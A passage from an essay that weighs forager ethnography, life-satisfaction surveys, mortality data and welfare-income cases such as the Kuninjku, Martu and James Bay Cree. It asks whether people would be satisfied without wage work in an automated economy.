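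The usual explanation is that people settle beside a rich, predictable food source, such as a salmon stream, which is valuable enough for a family or kin group to defend. Others then need the owners' permission to fish, and may give labor or political support in return. They can no longer move away from the owners without giving up the stream. Owners can also store what they take and leave the fishing site to their children. Each step removes one of the conditions that Woodburn thought kept people equal. An account of the Yaka of Central Africa, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*, likewise attributes their equality to nobody being able to gain power by withholding vital resources.

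It is harder to say how common ranked foragers were in the past. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that anthropologists have relied too heavily on small, mobile, egalitarian bands as a model of early human life. Farmers have pushed many recent foragers into poor habitats, but the rich coasts and rivers where ranks tend to develop were once open to foragers. Singh and Glowacki think that settled and stratified societies existed long before farming. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow make a similar case, but their archaeological evidence covers only the last 20,000 years, about a tenth of our species' existence.

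This criticism weakens arguments like Peter Gray's, which treat equality as the original human condition. For a modern economy, what creates rank matters more than when it first appeared. The Northwest Coast, where slaves worked without wages, suggests that rank depends less on whether people earn wages than on whether a few people control something everyone else needs.

### What standing depended on

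In the egalitarian bands, people mostly gained standing by being useful. They respected good hunters, healers and storytellers, and they wanted leaders who were modest, generous and spoke well. *Hxaro* partnerships followed a similar pattern over a lifetime. Young !Kung adults began with about 13 partners and had about 24 by the time their first child was old enough to marry. The number fell to about 12 in old age, when they could travel and produce less. Older people still had partners, but fewer than when they were best able to make use of them.

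Foragers who did not contribute faced disapproval. Gray wrote that foragers put no pressure on anyone who preferred to stay in camp, but Thomson and colleagues describe intense public pressure to hunt, and cite Lorna Marshall's observation that people regarded freeloaders as lazy. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because Wiessner observed successful !Kung hunters taking breaks. But those hunters had already contributed, and people expected them to do so again.

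Foragers could also gain status in ways other than being useful. Ache men gained it by killing people, and nobles on the Northwest Coast inherited it. Still, the evidence is enough to reject the idea that people need wages to have standing in their community. A wage worker who loses a job may also lose standing, but only in societies where jobs are the main way of contributing.

Full automation would pose a harder problem, because people might no longer need anything others could contribute. The Meriam are the closest case. By 1998, their turtle hunters still had prestige even though the Meriam could buy food at a store and got some of their income from welfare payments. But the hunters' neighbors still wanted turtle for feasts, and no machine was supplying it.

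## How satisfied foragers say they are, and how healthy they were

Gray's argument holds only if foragers lived well, which Sahlins could only infer from their behavior. Researchers have since asked people in many small-scale societies to rate their lives. Most gave favorable answers, but few of the people asked lived by foraging. Demographers have also counted births and deaths in several forager populations and found high death rates, especially among children.

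### Satisfied people with little money

Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, asked 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The average was 6.8. Farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, gave the lowest ratings (5.1 on average) and farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala the highest (8.6). Three other sites averaged above 8. Only 64 percent of the households had received any cash during the study, and the researchers estimated that annual income at most sites was below $1,000 a person.

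These scores are high by the standards of the Gallup World Poll. In the Gallup figures that the researchers used, no country with output per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. But Gallup asks a different question. Its interviewers describe a ladder from the worst possible life to the best and ask people which step they are on, which may make them think of income. The World Values Survey asks about satisfaction directly, and its latest averages were one point higher than Gallup's for the same countries. Subtracting one point from 6.8 gives 5.8, which is still above the average of every country in Gallup's poorest group but no longer close to the averages of the richest.

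How interviewers explained the question may also have affected the answers. At four sites they gave examples of satisfying and unsatisfying things, such as good or bad health, and those sites averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 at the others. Galbraith and colleagues found that this difference could be due to chance, but with only four sites in one group, their test could easily have missed a real effect. The 1.3-point difference is more than a third of the gap between the least and most satisfied sites.

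The sample is a bigger problem for the affluent-forager thesis, because nearly all the sites were communities of farmers, herders or fishers. The researchers visited only villages with more than 20 households, which would rule out a Hadza camp of about 30 people. The Tsimane' of Bolivia are among the closest to foragers in the sample, and their average satisfaction score of 6.3 was below the overall mean.

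The survey is good evidence that people can be satisfied with very little money. Household wealth explained about 5 percent of the variation in individual ratings, and adding each person's village raised this to 35 percent. Something about the villages clearly mattered, but the survey did not establish what. Short working hours are one possible explanation, as are trust, safety and local habits in answering such questions.

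### The Hadza, the Poles and the Americans

The Hadza are a much better test, because many of them still live mainly by foraging. For *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (2020), Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues interviewed 145 Hadza in nine camps and 156 people in a provincial Polish town. Everyone answered a standard four-question happiness scale, scored from 1 to 7. The Hadza averaged 5.83, about 1.25 standard deviations above the Polish average. If happiness followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average Hadza would be happier than 89 percent of the Poles.

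This result depends heavily on the choice of Poland. Frackowiak and colleagues also collected published averages on the same scale from twelve other countries. An American sample averaged 5.62 and a Mexican one 5.68, which put the Hadza ahead by only 0.28 and 0.20 standard deviations. On the same bell-curve assumption, the average Hadza would be happier than about 61 percent of the Americans, though the American figures were nearly twenty years old. A Russian sample averaged 4.02. The Hadza scored at least as high as every group in the comparison, but the size of their lead varied by country.

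The researchers recruited Hadza participants by snowball sampling, in which participants lead researchers to other people. This is practical among scattered camps, but it can miss people who are isolated or ill. Frackowiak and colleagues acknowledge that neither sample necessarily represents its society.

An interpreter translated the questions into Swahili, which is not the Hadza's own language. To check whether the scale worked the same way in both groups, the researchers tested whether each question was as closely related to overall happiness in one group as in the other, and whether equally happy people from the two groups would answer it the same way. One question failed the first test and another failed the second. The researchers adjusted their statistical model for both differences and judged that the groups were still comparable. But each person's score was the unadjusted average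 of all four answers, so the gap of 1.25 could partly reflect the two questions that failed.

A year earlier, the team had asked 96 Hadza whether they had felt sad, mixed or happy in the previous week. The average was 2.91 out of 3, so at least nine in ten must have said they were happy. They may well have been happy, or some may have said so to be polite to the visitors. The researchers judged whether participants understood the questions from their own experience and from people's expressions, and did not repeat questions as a check.

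Happiness declined with age among the Poles but not among the Hadza. Frackowiak and colleagues suggest that older Hadza keep a respected role, for example as grandmothers who help raise children. In a 1980s survey of the !Kung, however, wellbeing was highest between 30 and 59 and lowest after 60.

### Moderate satisfaction among the Baka and the Punan

*Happy just because* (Reyes-García, Gallois and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 474 adults among the Baka of Cameroon, the Punan of Indonesian Borneo and the Tsimane'. The Baka and Punan were once nomadic foragers. Both still hunt and gather, but most now live in villages, where the Baka also farm and many Punan earn wages. The fieldworkers first spent six months learning the languages and testing the questions. They then asked each person up to four times over a year whether life was very bad (0), not good (1), fair (2), good (3) or very good (4).

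"Good" was the most common answer in all three societies, and the averages fell between "fair" and "good". The researchers converted these averages to a ten-point scale to compare them with national surveys, and the Tsimane' and Punan scored below the averages for Bolivia and Indonesia. The conversion seems mistaken, because it doubles the scores, so someone who always answered "very good" would get only 8. Multiplying by 2.5 instead makes the best answer worth 10 and puts all three peoples above their national averages.

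| People | Average answer (0–4) | Doubled, as published | Multiplied by 2.5 | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baka | 2.73 | 5.5 | 6.8 | Cameroon, 4.2 |
| Tsimane' | 2.51 | 5.0 | 6.3 | Bolivia, 6.0 |
| Punan | 2.31 | 4.6 | 5.8 | Indonesia, 5.4 |

The corrected Tsimane' score matches the 6.3 that Galbraith and colleagues found several years later. But answers chosen from five phrases don't convert precisely to a ten-point scale, so the small leads of the Tsimane' and Punan mean little.

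The interviewers asked people to explain each answer, but people gave no reason for 41 percent of their answers, and some just smiled or laughed. They were much more likely to explain a low rating than a high one. Health was a leading reason, accounting for 63 percent of the explanations among the Punan, 41 percent among the Tsimane' and 20 percent among the Baka. When the Punan mentioned health, they were usually explaining why life was bad.

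Gurven, Buoro and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations*, reanalyzed nearly the same data and confirmed that health matters. Of the factors they considered, the number of days a person was too sick to work had the strongest and most consistent effect on satisfaction. They also examined ratings by nearly 7,000 forest users in 23 low-income countries, where averages ranged from 2.3 out of 5 in Ethiopia to 3.9 in India. People who had recently lost a relative, crops or livestock were less satisfied, and people with someone to rely on for help were more satisfied. The ratings must therefore reflect something about how people's lives were going, since politeness alone would not produce this pattern.

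In a third study, Gurven and colleagues gave 1,872 Tsimane' a 16-question inventory of depression symptoms. Scores rose with age through most of adulthood. Among people aged 40 to 70, health and the ability to do everyday tasks explained 26 percent of the variation in scores, while age alone explained 3 percent. The researchers suggest that where nobody has a pension, people's value to others depends on what they can do, so frail people may lose standing and self-worth as well as comfort. That would fit the idea that people suffer when others no longer need them. But pain and illness are also depressing in themselves, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

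### Why gatherer ancestry is weak evidence

Basilico (2026), in *Gatherer ancestry associated with national happiness*, took a less direct approach, asking whether countries are happier if more of their people descend from societies that lived mainly by gathering. He estimated this share by matching the languages spoken in each country to 1,265 societies described in an ethnographic atlas. He then compared it with average happiness in about 100 countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. After controlling for income, he found that each additional percentage point of gatherer ancestry went with 0.136 more happiness (a coefficient of 13.58).

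The shares are minute. On average, 0.048 percent of a country's population counted as descended from gatherers, or about one person in 2,000, and the highest share was 1.26 percent. At that maximum, the model predicts 0.17 more happiness than in a country with no gatherer ancestry:

$$13.58 \times 0.0126 \approx 0.17$$

There are too few descendants to account for this. Countries without gatherer ancestry averaged about 0.7, so even if every descendant scored 1, the national average would rise by less than 0.004. Basilico suggests that the cultural influence of gatherers may extend beyond their numbers, but he warns against reading the result as cause and effect. It is at least as likely that countries where gatherers' languages survive have something else in common.

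Ancestry from societies that lived mainly by hunting had no clear association with happiness once he compared countries within continents. This counts against explanations based on the foraging life in general. Even a sound correlation would describe people who mostly live in modern economies, so it would not show how satisfied their ancestors were or whether short working hours contributed.

### How hungry the !Kung were

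Kaplan cites several people who lived with or examined the !Kung and thought the !Kung did not get enough to eat. Lorna Marshall told the 1966 conference that the people she knew were very thin and constantly anxious about food. Nancy Howell wrote that they often complained of hunger at all times of year. She thought they rarely starved to death, but that hunger probably contributed to many deaths from infections and parasites. The medical researchers Truswell and Hansen concluded that a chronic or seasonal shortage of calories might be a major reason the !Kung were shorter than most other people.

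Lee disagreed, arguing that his critics were judging !Kung bodies by Western standards and that small people are not necessarily hungry. But he accepted that childhood undernutrition might have contributed to their small size, and reported that !Kung who grew up at cattle posts, on milk and grain, became significantly taller. This is the most telling evidence in the dispute because it compares !Kung with other !Kung. It suggests that the foraging diet limited growth, although it does not show how often adults went hungry.

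Konner and his colleague Marjorie Shostak found that adults generally remembered going without food and other things, and spoke of it with frustration and anger. This is hard to reconcile with Sahlins's claim that foragers' wants were few and easily satisfied.

Howell also wrote that there was "a great deal of leisure" in a !Kung camp, even at the worst time of the year. People could be hungry and idle at the same time, as they were when the mongongo crop failed in 1974.

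### Life expectancy and the deaths of children

*Longevity Among Hunter‐Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2007) combines demographic studies of five forager peoples and provides the most complete figures on survival. On average, 57 percent of children lived to 15. Of those who did, 64 percent lived to 45, and people who reached 45 could expect to live about 21 more years.

| People | Life expectancy at birth | Reached age 15 | Reached age 45 |
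|---|---|---|---|
| Ache, before settlement | 37 | 66% | 43% |
| !Kung, earlier period | 36 | 59% | 39% |
| Hadza | 34 | 57% | 40% |
| Hiwi | 27 | 53% | 29% |
| Agta, earlier period | 21 | 45% | 26% |
| Sweden, 1751–59 | 34 | 60% | 43% |

A life expectancy in the thirties does not mean that people usually died in their thirties. Many children died, which pulled down the average, while the most common age of death for adults was about 70. Gurven and Kaplan describe the pattern with a model that adds three risks:

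$$h(x) = a_1 e^{-b_1 x} + a_2 + a_3 e^{b_3 x}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the rate of death per year at age $x$. The first term represents the dangers of infancy and early childhood, which fade quickly. The second is a constant risk from causes such as accidents and violence. The third is the risk from aging, which starts small and grows exponentially.

For the Hadza, the estimates are $a_1 = 0.351$, $b_1 = 0.895$, $a_2 = 0.011$, $a_3 = 0.0000067$ and $b_3 = 0.125$. These imply a death rate of 0.36 a year at birth, which falls fast enough that only about a fifth of infants die in their first year. The risk is 1.1 percent a year by age 10, stays close to that until about 40, and reaches 5 percent at 70. A Hadza who survived childhood therefore had a reasonable chance of a long life.

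Eighteenth-century Swedes had death rates similar to those of the Hadza and the !Kung, so these rates are not unique to foraging. But *Human uniqueness?*, which compares small-scale societies with chimpanzees, reports that average mortality was somewhat higher among foragers than among the other small-scale societies at nearly all ages. Newer data still show high mortality among the Raute, foragers in Nepal. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* reports a life expectancy at birth of 27.6 years for females and 21.1 for males.

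Life expectancy rose to about 50 among both the !Kung and the Ache after they settled, but it was still 21 among the Agta after they had become peasants.

### Violence

The constant risk of death in the model was highest among the Hiwi, at 2 percent a year. That risk alone would kill about 45 percent of 15-year-olds before they reached 45. Hawks reports in *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers* that only 43 percent of Hiwi males born into the conditions before 1960 could expect to reach 30. The study he summarizes, *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers*, attributes much of the difference in mortality between the Hiwi and other foragers to violence. It argues that Stone Age people may have been more like the Hiwi than like the better-known forager peoples, who died mostly of disease.

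Nobody can be sure which people is the better model. Hawks notes that causes of death differ considerably between forager peoples, so there is no typical forager rate of killing. The Ache show how much difference violence could make. After they settled, their constant risk of death fell from 1.3 to 0.3 percent a year, and the share who lived to 45 rose from 43 to 64 percent. In an earlier draft of the longevity study, Gurven and Kaplan (2006) attribute the lower mortality largely to fewer homicides and forest accidents under the influence of missionaries and the state.

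### Happy adults and dead children

Hadza adults rated themselves about as happy as Americans did, but 43 percent of Hadza children died before they were 15. Hadza mothers had 6.2 children on average, so a mother could expect to lose two or three.

Surveys of adults leave out the children who died, so the average rating of 5.83 describes only the lives of people who survived to give one. Whether foragers "were well" depends partly on whether those children count, and if they do, no rating from the survivors can make up for their deaths.

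The survivors' ratings are also hard to interpret. Company, freedom and a varied day may have made life good despite the losses, or people may have adjusted to hardships they saw no way to avoid, or compared themselves with neighbors who had suffered the same ones. Gurven and colleagues found that illness and bereavement lowered people's ratings, which is evidence against complete adjustment. But they compared people within the same communities, and a hardship that nearly everyone shared could lower everyone's idea of a normal life without showing up in the differences between them.

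### Whether short hours made people satisfied

None of these surveys examines whether people's satisfaction varies with the hours they worked. Galbraith and colleagues related satisfaction to wealth. Frackowiak and colleagues compared two peoples who differ in almost every way, and they list pollution, access to firearms and community size among the other possible reasons for the gap.

Reyes-García and colleagues come closest, because they interviewed the Baka at different times of year. Satisfaction was highest, at 2.9 out of 4, when the Baka went to forest camps to hunt and collect honey, and lowest, at 2.06, when they cleared their fields. The workload peaked during field clearing, which fits the idea that long hours make people unhappy, but food was also scarce then. Hunger could explain the low ratings just as well, and so could a preference for the forest over the farm. The two averages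 also come from partly different people, with 46 answers from the field-clearing season and 123 from the forest-camp season.

People who were too ill to work had more time away from work but were less satisfied, and illness is the obvious cause. Free time would therefore be a poor measure of wellbeing even if researchers had recorded it. To learn whether free time itself affects satisfaction, they would need to follow the same people as their working hours changed while their food and health stayed the same.

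Reyes-García and colleagues also mention research in Arctic Alaska that linked wage income and job opportunities to lower life satisfaction. Income from other sources, which left people time for subsistence activities such as hunting, was linked to higher satisfaction. This suggests that people valued having time for work they preferred. The finding is encouraging for anyone who hopes to replace wages with a guaranteed income, but it gives no reason to think these people would have been as satisfied with nothing useful to do.

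### Hardships that automation could remove

A rich automated economy could avoid most of the hardships foragers faced. It could feed everyone and give children clean water, vaccines and medical care, provided that people without wages could still get these things. Defenders of Gray's argument can therefore say that if the Hadza were about as happy as Americans despite hunger and the deaths of their children, people with the same free time and none of those hardships might be happier still.

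This works only if whatever made the Hadza happy would survive the change. Frackowiak and colleagues suspect it was mainly their close communities, equality and cooperation. Removing the danger of hunger would be worth doing for the children's sake alone, but it would also remove one reason people stayed close.

Violence may also persist after scarcity ends. The Ache became safer after outsiders intervened in their lives, and more food from machines would not by itself have stopped the killings.

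## What foragers did when food no longer depended on their work

Sahlins took the Hadza's refusal to farm as evidence that they valued free time above goods, writing that they "reject the neolithic revolution in order to keep their leisure" (quoted in Kaplan). But Woodburn reported that the Hadza much preferred porridge made from farmers' maize and millet to the roots and berries they gathered. The roots were tough and had little taste, and eating a lot of one kind of berry split the lips and tongue.

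The Hadza turned down farm work but liked farm food. During the twentieth century, governments, missions and shops gave many foragers access to similar food with little or no farm work, through rations, welfare payments, wages and cheap flour. Their responses are evidence about whether foragers' wants really were limited, and whether people went on hunting and gathering once they could eat without it. None of these cases isolates the effect of easier access to food, because the food usually came with missionaries, officials or the loss of land.

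### Why people who want more may own little

Sahlins inferred modest wants from the fact that foragers owned little and stopped work early, but people who want a great deal may also do both. A family that had to carry everything it owned might leave behind a second cooking pot it would have liked to keep. If mobility is why foragers owned little, their possessions should multiply once they settle or get a vehicle, which should not happen if their wants are modest.

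Demand sharing discourages extra effort, as it did for the !Kung women who seldom gathered a surplus. A woman who would keep only two of the next ten kilograms of nuts she gathered might sensibly stay in camp, even if she would have liked all ten. Sharing also makes it hard to keep things. When an old !Kung man asked Lee for a blanket, Lee replied that the man would only give it away. The man said that he had been giving all his life, and "today I am old and want something for myself".

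Where moving became easier or less frequent, people wanted more possessions. The !Kung at /Xai/xai highly desired most possessions, from ostrich eggshell beads to shoes and watches, and Wiessner wrote in 1982 that nobody could still argue that they found wealth a burden. Altman asked in 1992 why modern foragers so often had "apparently insatiable demands" for rifles, motor vehicles, televisions and cassette recorders.

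Altman had earlier agreed with Sahlins. In *Hunter-gatherers and the state*, his thesis about the Mumeka outstation (which he spelled Momega), he concluded that people there had limited wants, even for shop goods, and that prestige came mainly from secret ritual knowledge. But he also found that they shared cash much as they shared meat, which made it very hard for anyone to accumulate money or goods. Their few possessions in 1980 are therefore weak evidence that they wanted little. Their wants may also have grown over the following decade, as Altman had acknowledged they might.

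In 1992 Nurit Bird-David, an anthropologist who worked with the Nayaka of South India, wrote that Sahlins's argument, "duly updated and reconceptualized", still held, but she based it instead on how foragers see their surroundings. *Feeding Nayaka children and English readers* restates her related argument from 1990 that the Nayaka, like the Mbuti and the Batek, regard the forest as a parent who feeds its children unconditionally, whereas neighbors who farm expect the land to yield only in return for work and proper conduct. People who are confident of being fed have little reason to store food or work ahead.

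Affluence in this sense means trusting the food supply, and people who trust it can still want many things. The same person could seek little from a forest and a great deal from a visitor with a truck, which would fit both of Altman's observations. This version is harder to test than the original because an observer can read almost any short working day as a sign of trust. It also seems to fit tropical forests better than the Kalahari, where many !Kung worried about food.

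### Hunters who could have stopped sooner

Ache hunting records offer a more direct test. Hawkes and colleagues had data on 27 men who hunted for an average of 6.9 hours a day on foraging trips in 1980. Men who caught more per hour tended to hunt for more hours a day (a correlation of 0.64), whereas they should have stopped sooner if their wants had been fixed. The Ache were not short of food on these trips, eating about 3,600 kilocalories each per day.

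Some of the men sometimes hunted with shotguns. With a bow, a man brought in 0.54 kilograms an hour and hunted for about 6.5 hours a day. With a gun, he brought in 1.6 kilograms an hour and could have matched a bow hunter's daily catch in a little over two hours, but men with guns hunted for 6.9 hours. Guns and ammunition were scarce, though, so a man who had a gun for the day had good reason to keep hunting.

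Other peoples did cut back. Among the Yanomamo, who garden and hunt in the Amazon, the better hunters hunted less (a correlation of −0.65 among 12 men). Their neighbors, the Ye'kwana, hunted with shotguns for about an hour a day, half as long as Yanomamo men with bows. These results fit the idea that people with limited needs stop working once those needs are met. Hawkes and colleagues suggest instead that Yanomamo men hurried home because enemies might abduct their wives, but they had no data to test this, and they later acknowledged that gardeners also have other useful work to do.

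The Ache results are evidence against the idea that hunters wanted only a fixed amount of meat. They do not show that Ache wants in general had no limit, and a hunter may stay out to build his reputation after his family has enough to eat. The correlation could also arise because men who hunt longer become more skilled through practice.

### The food people stopped gathering

When foragers could get farm food, they often gave up their starchy plant foods first. Drought ruined the mongongo crop in part of the Kalahari in 1979, and the government sent food. The next year's crop was good, but people hardly touched it because most preferred maize meal. In the Western Desert of Australia, flour replaced the wild seeds that women used to collect and grind. At Mumeka, almost everyone switched to bought carbohydrates. Young (1989), reviewing Altman's book about the outstation, attributes this to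 the low return on the labor of getting carbohydrates from the bush. The Fish Creek volunteers had shown the same preference earlier when they walked to the mission for flour.

This is some evidence against the claim that foragers already had everything they wanted. It is consistent with the claim that they disliked unnecessary work, because flour saved hours of digging, cracking or grinding.

Among these peoples, researchers compared foraging days and settlement days in detail only for the Ache. In *Ache at the Settlement* (1987), Hawkes, Kaplan and colleagues followed 45 adults at a Catholic mission colony in 1981 and 1982. They had lived entirely by foraging until the 1970s and still went on long trips into the forest.

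| Ache men, minutes a day | In the forest | At the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Getting or producing food | 373 | 115 |
| Sitting or standing with nothing in hand | 155 | 220 |
| Playing or watching sports | – | 74 |
| Building and maintaining camp or house | 8 | 68 |
| Processing food | 18 | 51 |
| Actively looking after children | 10 | 22 |

At the settlement, men spent over four hours less a day getting food. They used that time for sitting, sports and housebuilding in roughly equal parts, and for smaller amounts of other activities. Women spent only 16 minutes less getting food and 68 minutes more processing it, but they were also spared nearly two hours of walking and carrying.

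Free food explains little of the change. Mission and shop food supplied only about 200 kilocalories per person per day, and most of the rest came from people's own fields. The comparison is therefore mainly between foraging and farming. Farming took less time, but the observations did not cover the months of heaviest clearing and planting.

Yet the Ache kept going back to the forest, where the working day was longer, so they did not put leisure above everything else. Adults in the sample spent at least 22 to 25 percent of their time there. Meat is a likely reason, because it supplied 47 to 77 percent of their calories in the forest but appeared in only about a fifth of the meals that researchers saw at the settlement. They may also have gone for company. In the forest, women were nearly always within sight and hearing of other women, while at the settlement they spent 27 percent of their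 time alone or with only their children. Better hunters spent no more time in the forest than poor ones, although their hours on foraging trips did differ.

### Hunting with a welfare income

The Kuninjku of Arnhem Land had a better alternative to foraging than the Ache did. The government had gathered many of them in the township of Maningrida, which had a shop. Curchin (2024) recounts that they chose to move to tiny outstations on their clan lands, and hunting revived. At Mumeka in 1979 and 1980, adults still spent 2.6 hours a day getting food, though bought food supplied more than half their energy.

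Welfare payments were only just arriving then. *Altman case study 1* (Altman 2009) compares that year with 2002–03, when the same people had full access to social security. It counts wild food as income at its estimated cash value.

| Share of Kuninjku income | 1979–80 | 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting, fishing and gathering | 64% | 32% |
| Welfare and other state payments | 26% | 57% |
| Art sales | 10% | About the same |

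Wild food's share could have halved even if people hunted as much as before. The shares would have changed in the same way if the value of wild food had stayed constant while state payments grew a little over fourfold and art sales roughly doubled. Hunting did survive two decades of growing welfare income, but the figures come from outstations, and the people who moved there were probably those who most wanted to hunt. Mumeka had only 45 to 50 residents, and Young suspects that Altman undercounted women's food because they ate some of it before returning to camp.

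Some of the later payments came through a federal work program. An account in Inside Story describes them as a degree of basic income security without income or activity tests. Until 2007, the Kuninjku used this security to do more of what they did best: hunting and fishing for food, and making art to sell. By 2008, about a hundred artists were together earning over a million Australian dollars a year. Of these cases, this is the closest to an unconditional income, and the people who received it did not become idle.

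The Martu of the Western Desert also combine foraging with state support. In *Alternative Aboriginal Economies*, Codding, Bliege Bird and colleagues recorded how 50 people at Parnngurr, a remote community, spent their days over two months in 2010. Everyone without a job received welfare or a pension worth about 36 Australian dollars a day, and enough flour for a day's energy cost about $1.40. Yet women foraged on 13 percent of all days and men on 17 percent. Adults and older people together spent 52 percent of their working days foraging, 39 percent in wage work and 9 percent painting or making other goods for sale. Younger adults worked on 39 percent of all days, and older people on 58 percent.

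Codding and colleagues argue that people still forage because it is economically worthwhile. Foraging brought in about 1,200 kilocalories an hour, averaged over 1,876 outings, including failed ones. They found that a day of foraging yielded more than a day in the government work scheme, but they counted eight hours of foraging as a day and divided five days' wages by seven to get the scheme's daily pay. The two can instead be compared by the hour, since the scheme paid about $250 for a 40-hour week, or $6.25 an hour.

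| One hour's return | Kilocalories |
|---|---|
| Foraging | 1,200 |
| Wages spent on the usual mix of shop purchases | 1,240 |
| Wages spent on flour | 9,100 |
| Wages spent on frozen chicken | 300 |

Foraging is therefore a good way to get fresh meat but not calories. The figure of 1,200 also leaves out the drive to the hunting grounds, which can take an hour, and the cost of the vehicle and fuel. After counting these, the Martu may get less from hunting than they would from wage work, but nobody has measured this. Codding and colleagues say that foraging is viable only with some wages or state support, as is also the case for the Inuit.

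People also forage for reasons other than the returns. Those with more children or other dependents to feed, up to three, foraged more but did no more wage work. Children can come along, and adults cook together around a fire and share the catch, gladly including those who brought nothing. Codding and colleagues also note that Martu social life penalizes accumulation.

Some Martu treat mining jobs in a way that comes closer to Sahlins's idea of finite wants. The mines pay about $3,000 a fortnight, and people often work there only long enough to pay for a particular item or event. They may leave because they want little, or because mine shifts clash with funerals and initiations and they miss their families.

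### Paying the Cree to hunt

The James Bay Cree of northern Quebec negotiated an income for hunters, which Quebec set up in 1976 as part of a land agreement that followed plans for large industrial developments in the region. *A Review of the James Bay Cree Income Security and Trappers Support* (Feit, 1984) reports that the program paid people for their time, regardless of how much they caught. To qualify, the head of a family had to spend at least 120 days a year hunting, fishing, trapping or doing related work, which included travel, cooking, repairing equipment, making clothes and teaching children. At least 90 of those days had to be away from the settlements, and the total had to exceed the days spent in wage employment.

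Each adult received $23.64 (Canadian) for a day in the bush in 1982–83, for up to 240 days. Families could also receive a guaranteed amount, which shrank as their income rose:

$$B = 23.64\,d + \max\big(0,\; G - 0.4\,(23.64\,d + y)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the yearly benefit, $d$ is the total number of paid days for both adults, and $y$ is other countable income. The guarantee $G$ was $2,002 for each adult, plus $802 for each child and $802 for the family. A couple with three children and no other income, who each spent 150 days in the bush, earned $7,092 in daily payments. The program deducted 40 percent of that from their $7,212 guarantee, leaving a benefit of $4,375. Their total income was about $11,467, and another day in the bush would have added about $14.

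The income security program for Cree hunters paid out over three-quarters of its money as daily payments for time in the bush, so Feit did not regard it as a classical guaranteed income. *Income Security for Cree Hunters* (Scott and Feit, 1992) found from program files, interviews and fieldwork that, during the program's first two years, more people hunted intensively and stayed in the bush longer. Daily payments would be expected to have this effect, so the increase alone is little evidence of whether the Cree would have hunted without pay.

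Hunting was also expensive. Feit roughly estimates that it cost each adult hunter nearly $7,000 a year, and that a typical family produced about $10,000 worth of food, housing, heating and other goods for itself. On those figures, a family with one hunter would have gained about $3,000 before fur sales and program payments, while a family with two would have lost about $4,000. Many Cree had given up intensive hunting in the 1960s and early 1970s because of economic conditions, so some may have wanted to keep hunting but couldn't afford to. The payment both covered hunting costs and rewarded the time spent, and only a program that gave similar families the same money without conditions could separate the two effects.

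The things people did that the conditions didn't require are more informative. Hunters kept bringing in more food than their families needed and gave much of it away through networks across the Cree communities. They also bought many more manufactured goods, mostly things that made hunting safer or more efficient. Their wants grew with their income, but they mainly wanted things that supported the life they already led.

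The program still exists and has the same 120-day minimum (Economic Security Program for Cree Hunters, *The program*). Oceans North's *Harvesting as a way of life* (2025) gives the daily payment as $90.

### Land, control and recognition

The Ju/'hoansi in Canaan, a squatter settlement outside the Namibian town of Gobabis, fared much worse. Suzman's *How Hunter-Gatherers May Hold the Key to our Economic Future* describes about 4,000 people there, over half of them Ju/'hoansi, living with perennial hunger, despair, coughs that sound like tuberculosis and wounds that never seem to heal. White ranchers had taken the land during the previous century. They captured Ju/'hoansi to work on it, held children hostage to make their parents obey, and beat people regularly. By 1990 better technology had reduced the need for farm workers, and the newly independent government required farmers to pay and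 house them properly. The farmers kept as few as they could, and many of the rest ended up in Canaan.

Suzman connects these layoffs with automation, and machines did help make the workers redundant. But Canaan doesn't show what happens when people no longer need to work for food, because its residents often had too little food and had lost the land where they could have found more. Generations of violence and discrimination would probably have harmed them even if they had kept their jobs. Their misery is evidence about the effects of dispossession and of losing a wage with nothing to replace it.

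Access to land is the clearest difference between Canaan and the places where foraging continued. In those places, people with some money could still go hunting. The Cree secured legal hunting rights in the same agreement that provided their income, and Feit thought the payments would have been ineffective without those rights. The Australian state had protected the Kuninjku's land since 1931. The Martu won native title to most of their country in 2002 and 2003.

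Control over the terms of support mattered too, though its effect is harder to isolate. A board with equal numbers of Cree and Quebec appointees ran the hunters' program. Most changes needed the consent of both sides, and hunters could appeal if they did not get what they were owed under the rules. The Kuninjku had no such protection, and their expansion lasted only until 2007, when the federal government launched its Intervention in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory. Codding and colleagues report that governments and private funders had also begun refusing to pay for the Martu's vehicles and diesel, which made it harder for people to reach their land.

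Evidence on recognition is the thinnest. The Cree program treated hunting as an occupation and paid wives at the same rate as husbands, partly to keep families together when men left for the bush. Neighbors also wanted the meat. In Australia, by contrast, some people regard foraging as backward, and Codding and colleagues think this stigma may harm the Martu's mental health. None of these researchers measured how much respect contributed compared with money or land.

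Not everyone wanted the old life back in full. When Altman returned to Maningrida years later, one Kuninjku man told him that the old people had thought a lot about bush food but the new generation thought about white people's food. Balang, an artist profiled in Inside Story, stopped painting in 2012 after the global financial crisis hurt his sales and his agent ran into financial trouble, and he went onto welfare at 60. Asked in 2015 what a good life was, he said that the main thing was to have enough food, and that he liked "sometimes going bush, sometimes living here". Going home and hunting made him happy, but at the time the season had left him stranded in Maningrida.

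## Whether wage workers miss work or what comes with it

When Namibian ranchers dismissed the Ju/'hoansi who ended up in Canaan, those workers lost their wages and their work at the same time, so their misery cannot show which they missed. Most evidence on unemployment has the same problem, because people who lose a job lose several things together. A job provides pay and what the psychologist Marie Jahoda called the latent functions of employment: time structure, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity. It also consists of particular tasks, which the worker may enjoy or hate.

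Researchers have tried to separate work from what comes with it, and their results have three competing explanations. People may value work itself, in which case no income could fully replace it. They may value benefits that jobs supply now but that something else could supply later. Or they may suffer without a job because they are breaking a norm that others still follow, in which case the suffering might fade if hardly anyone had a job.

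### Marienthal and Jahoda's theory

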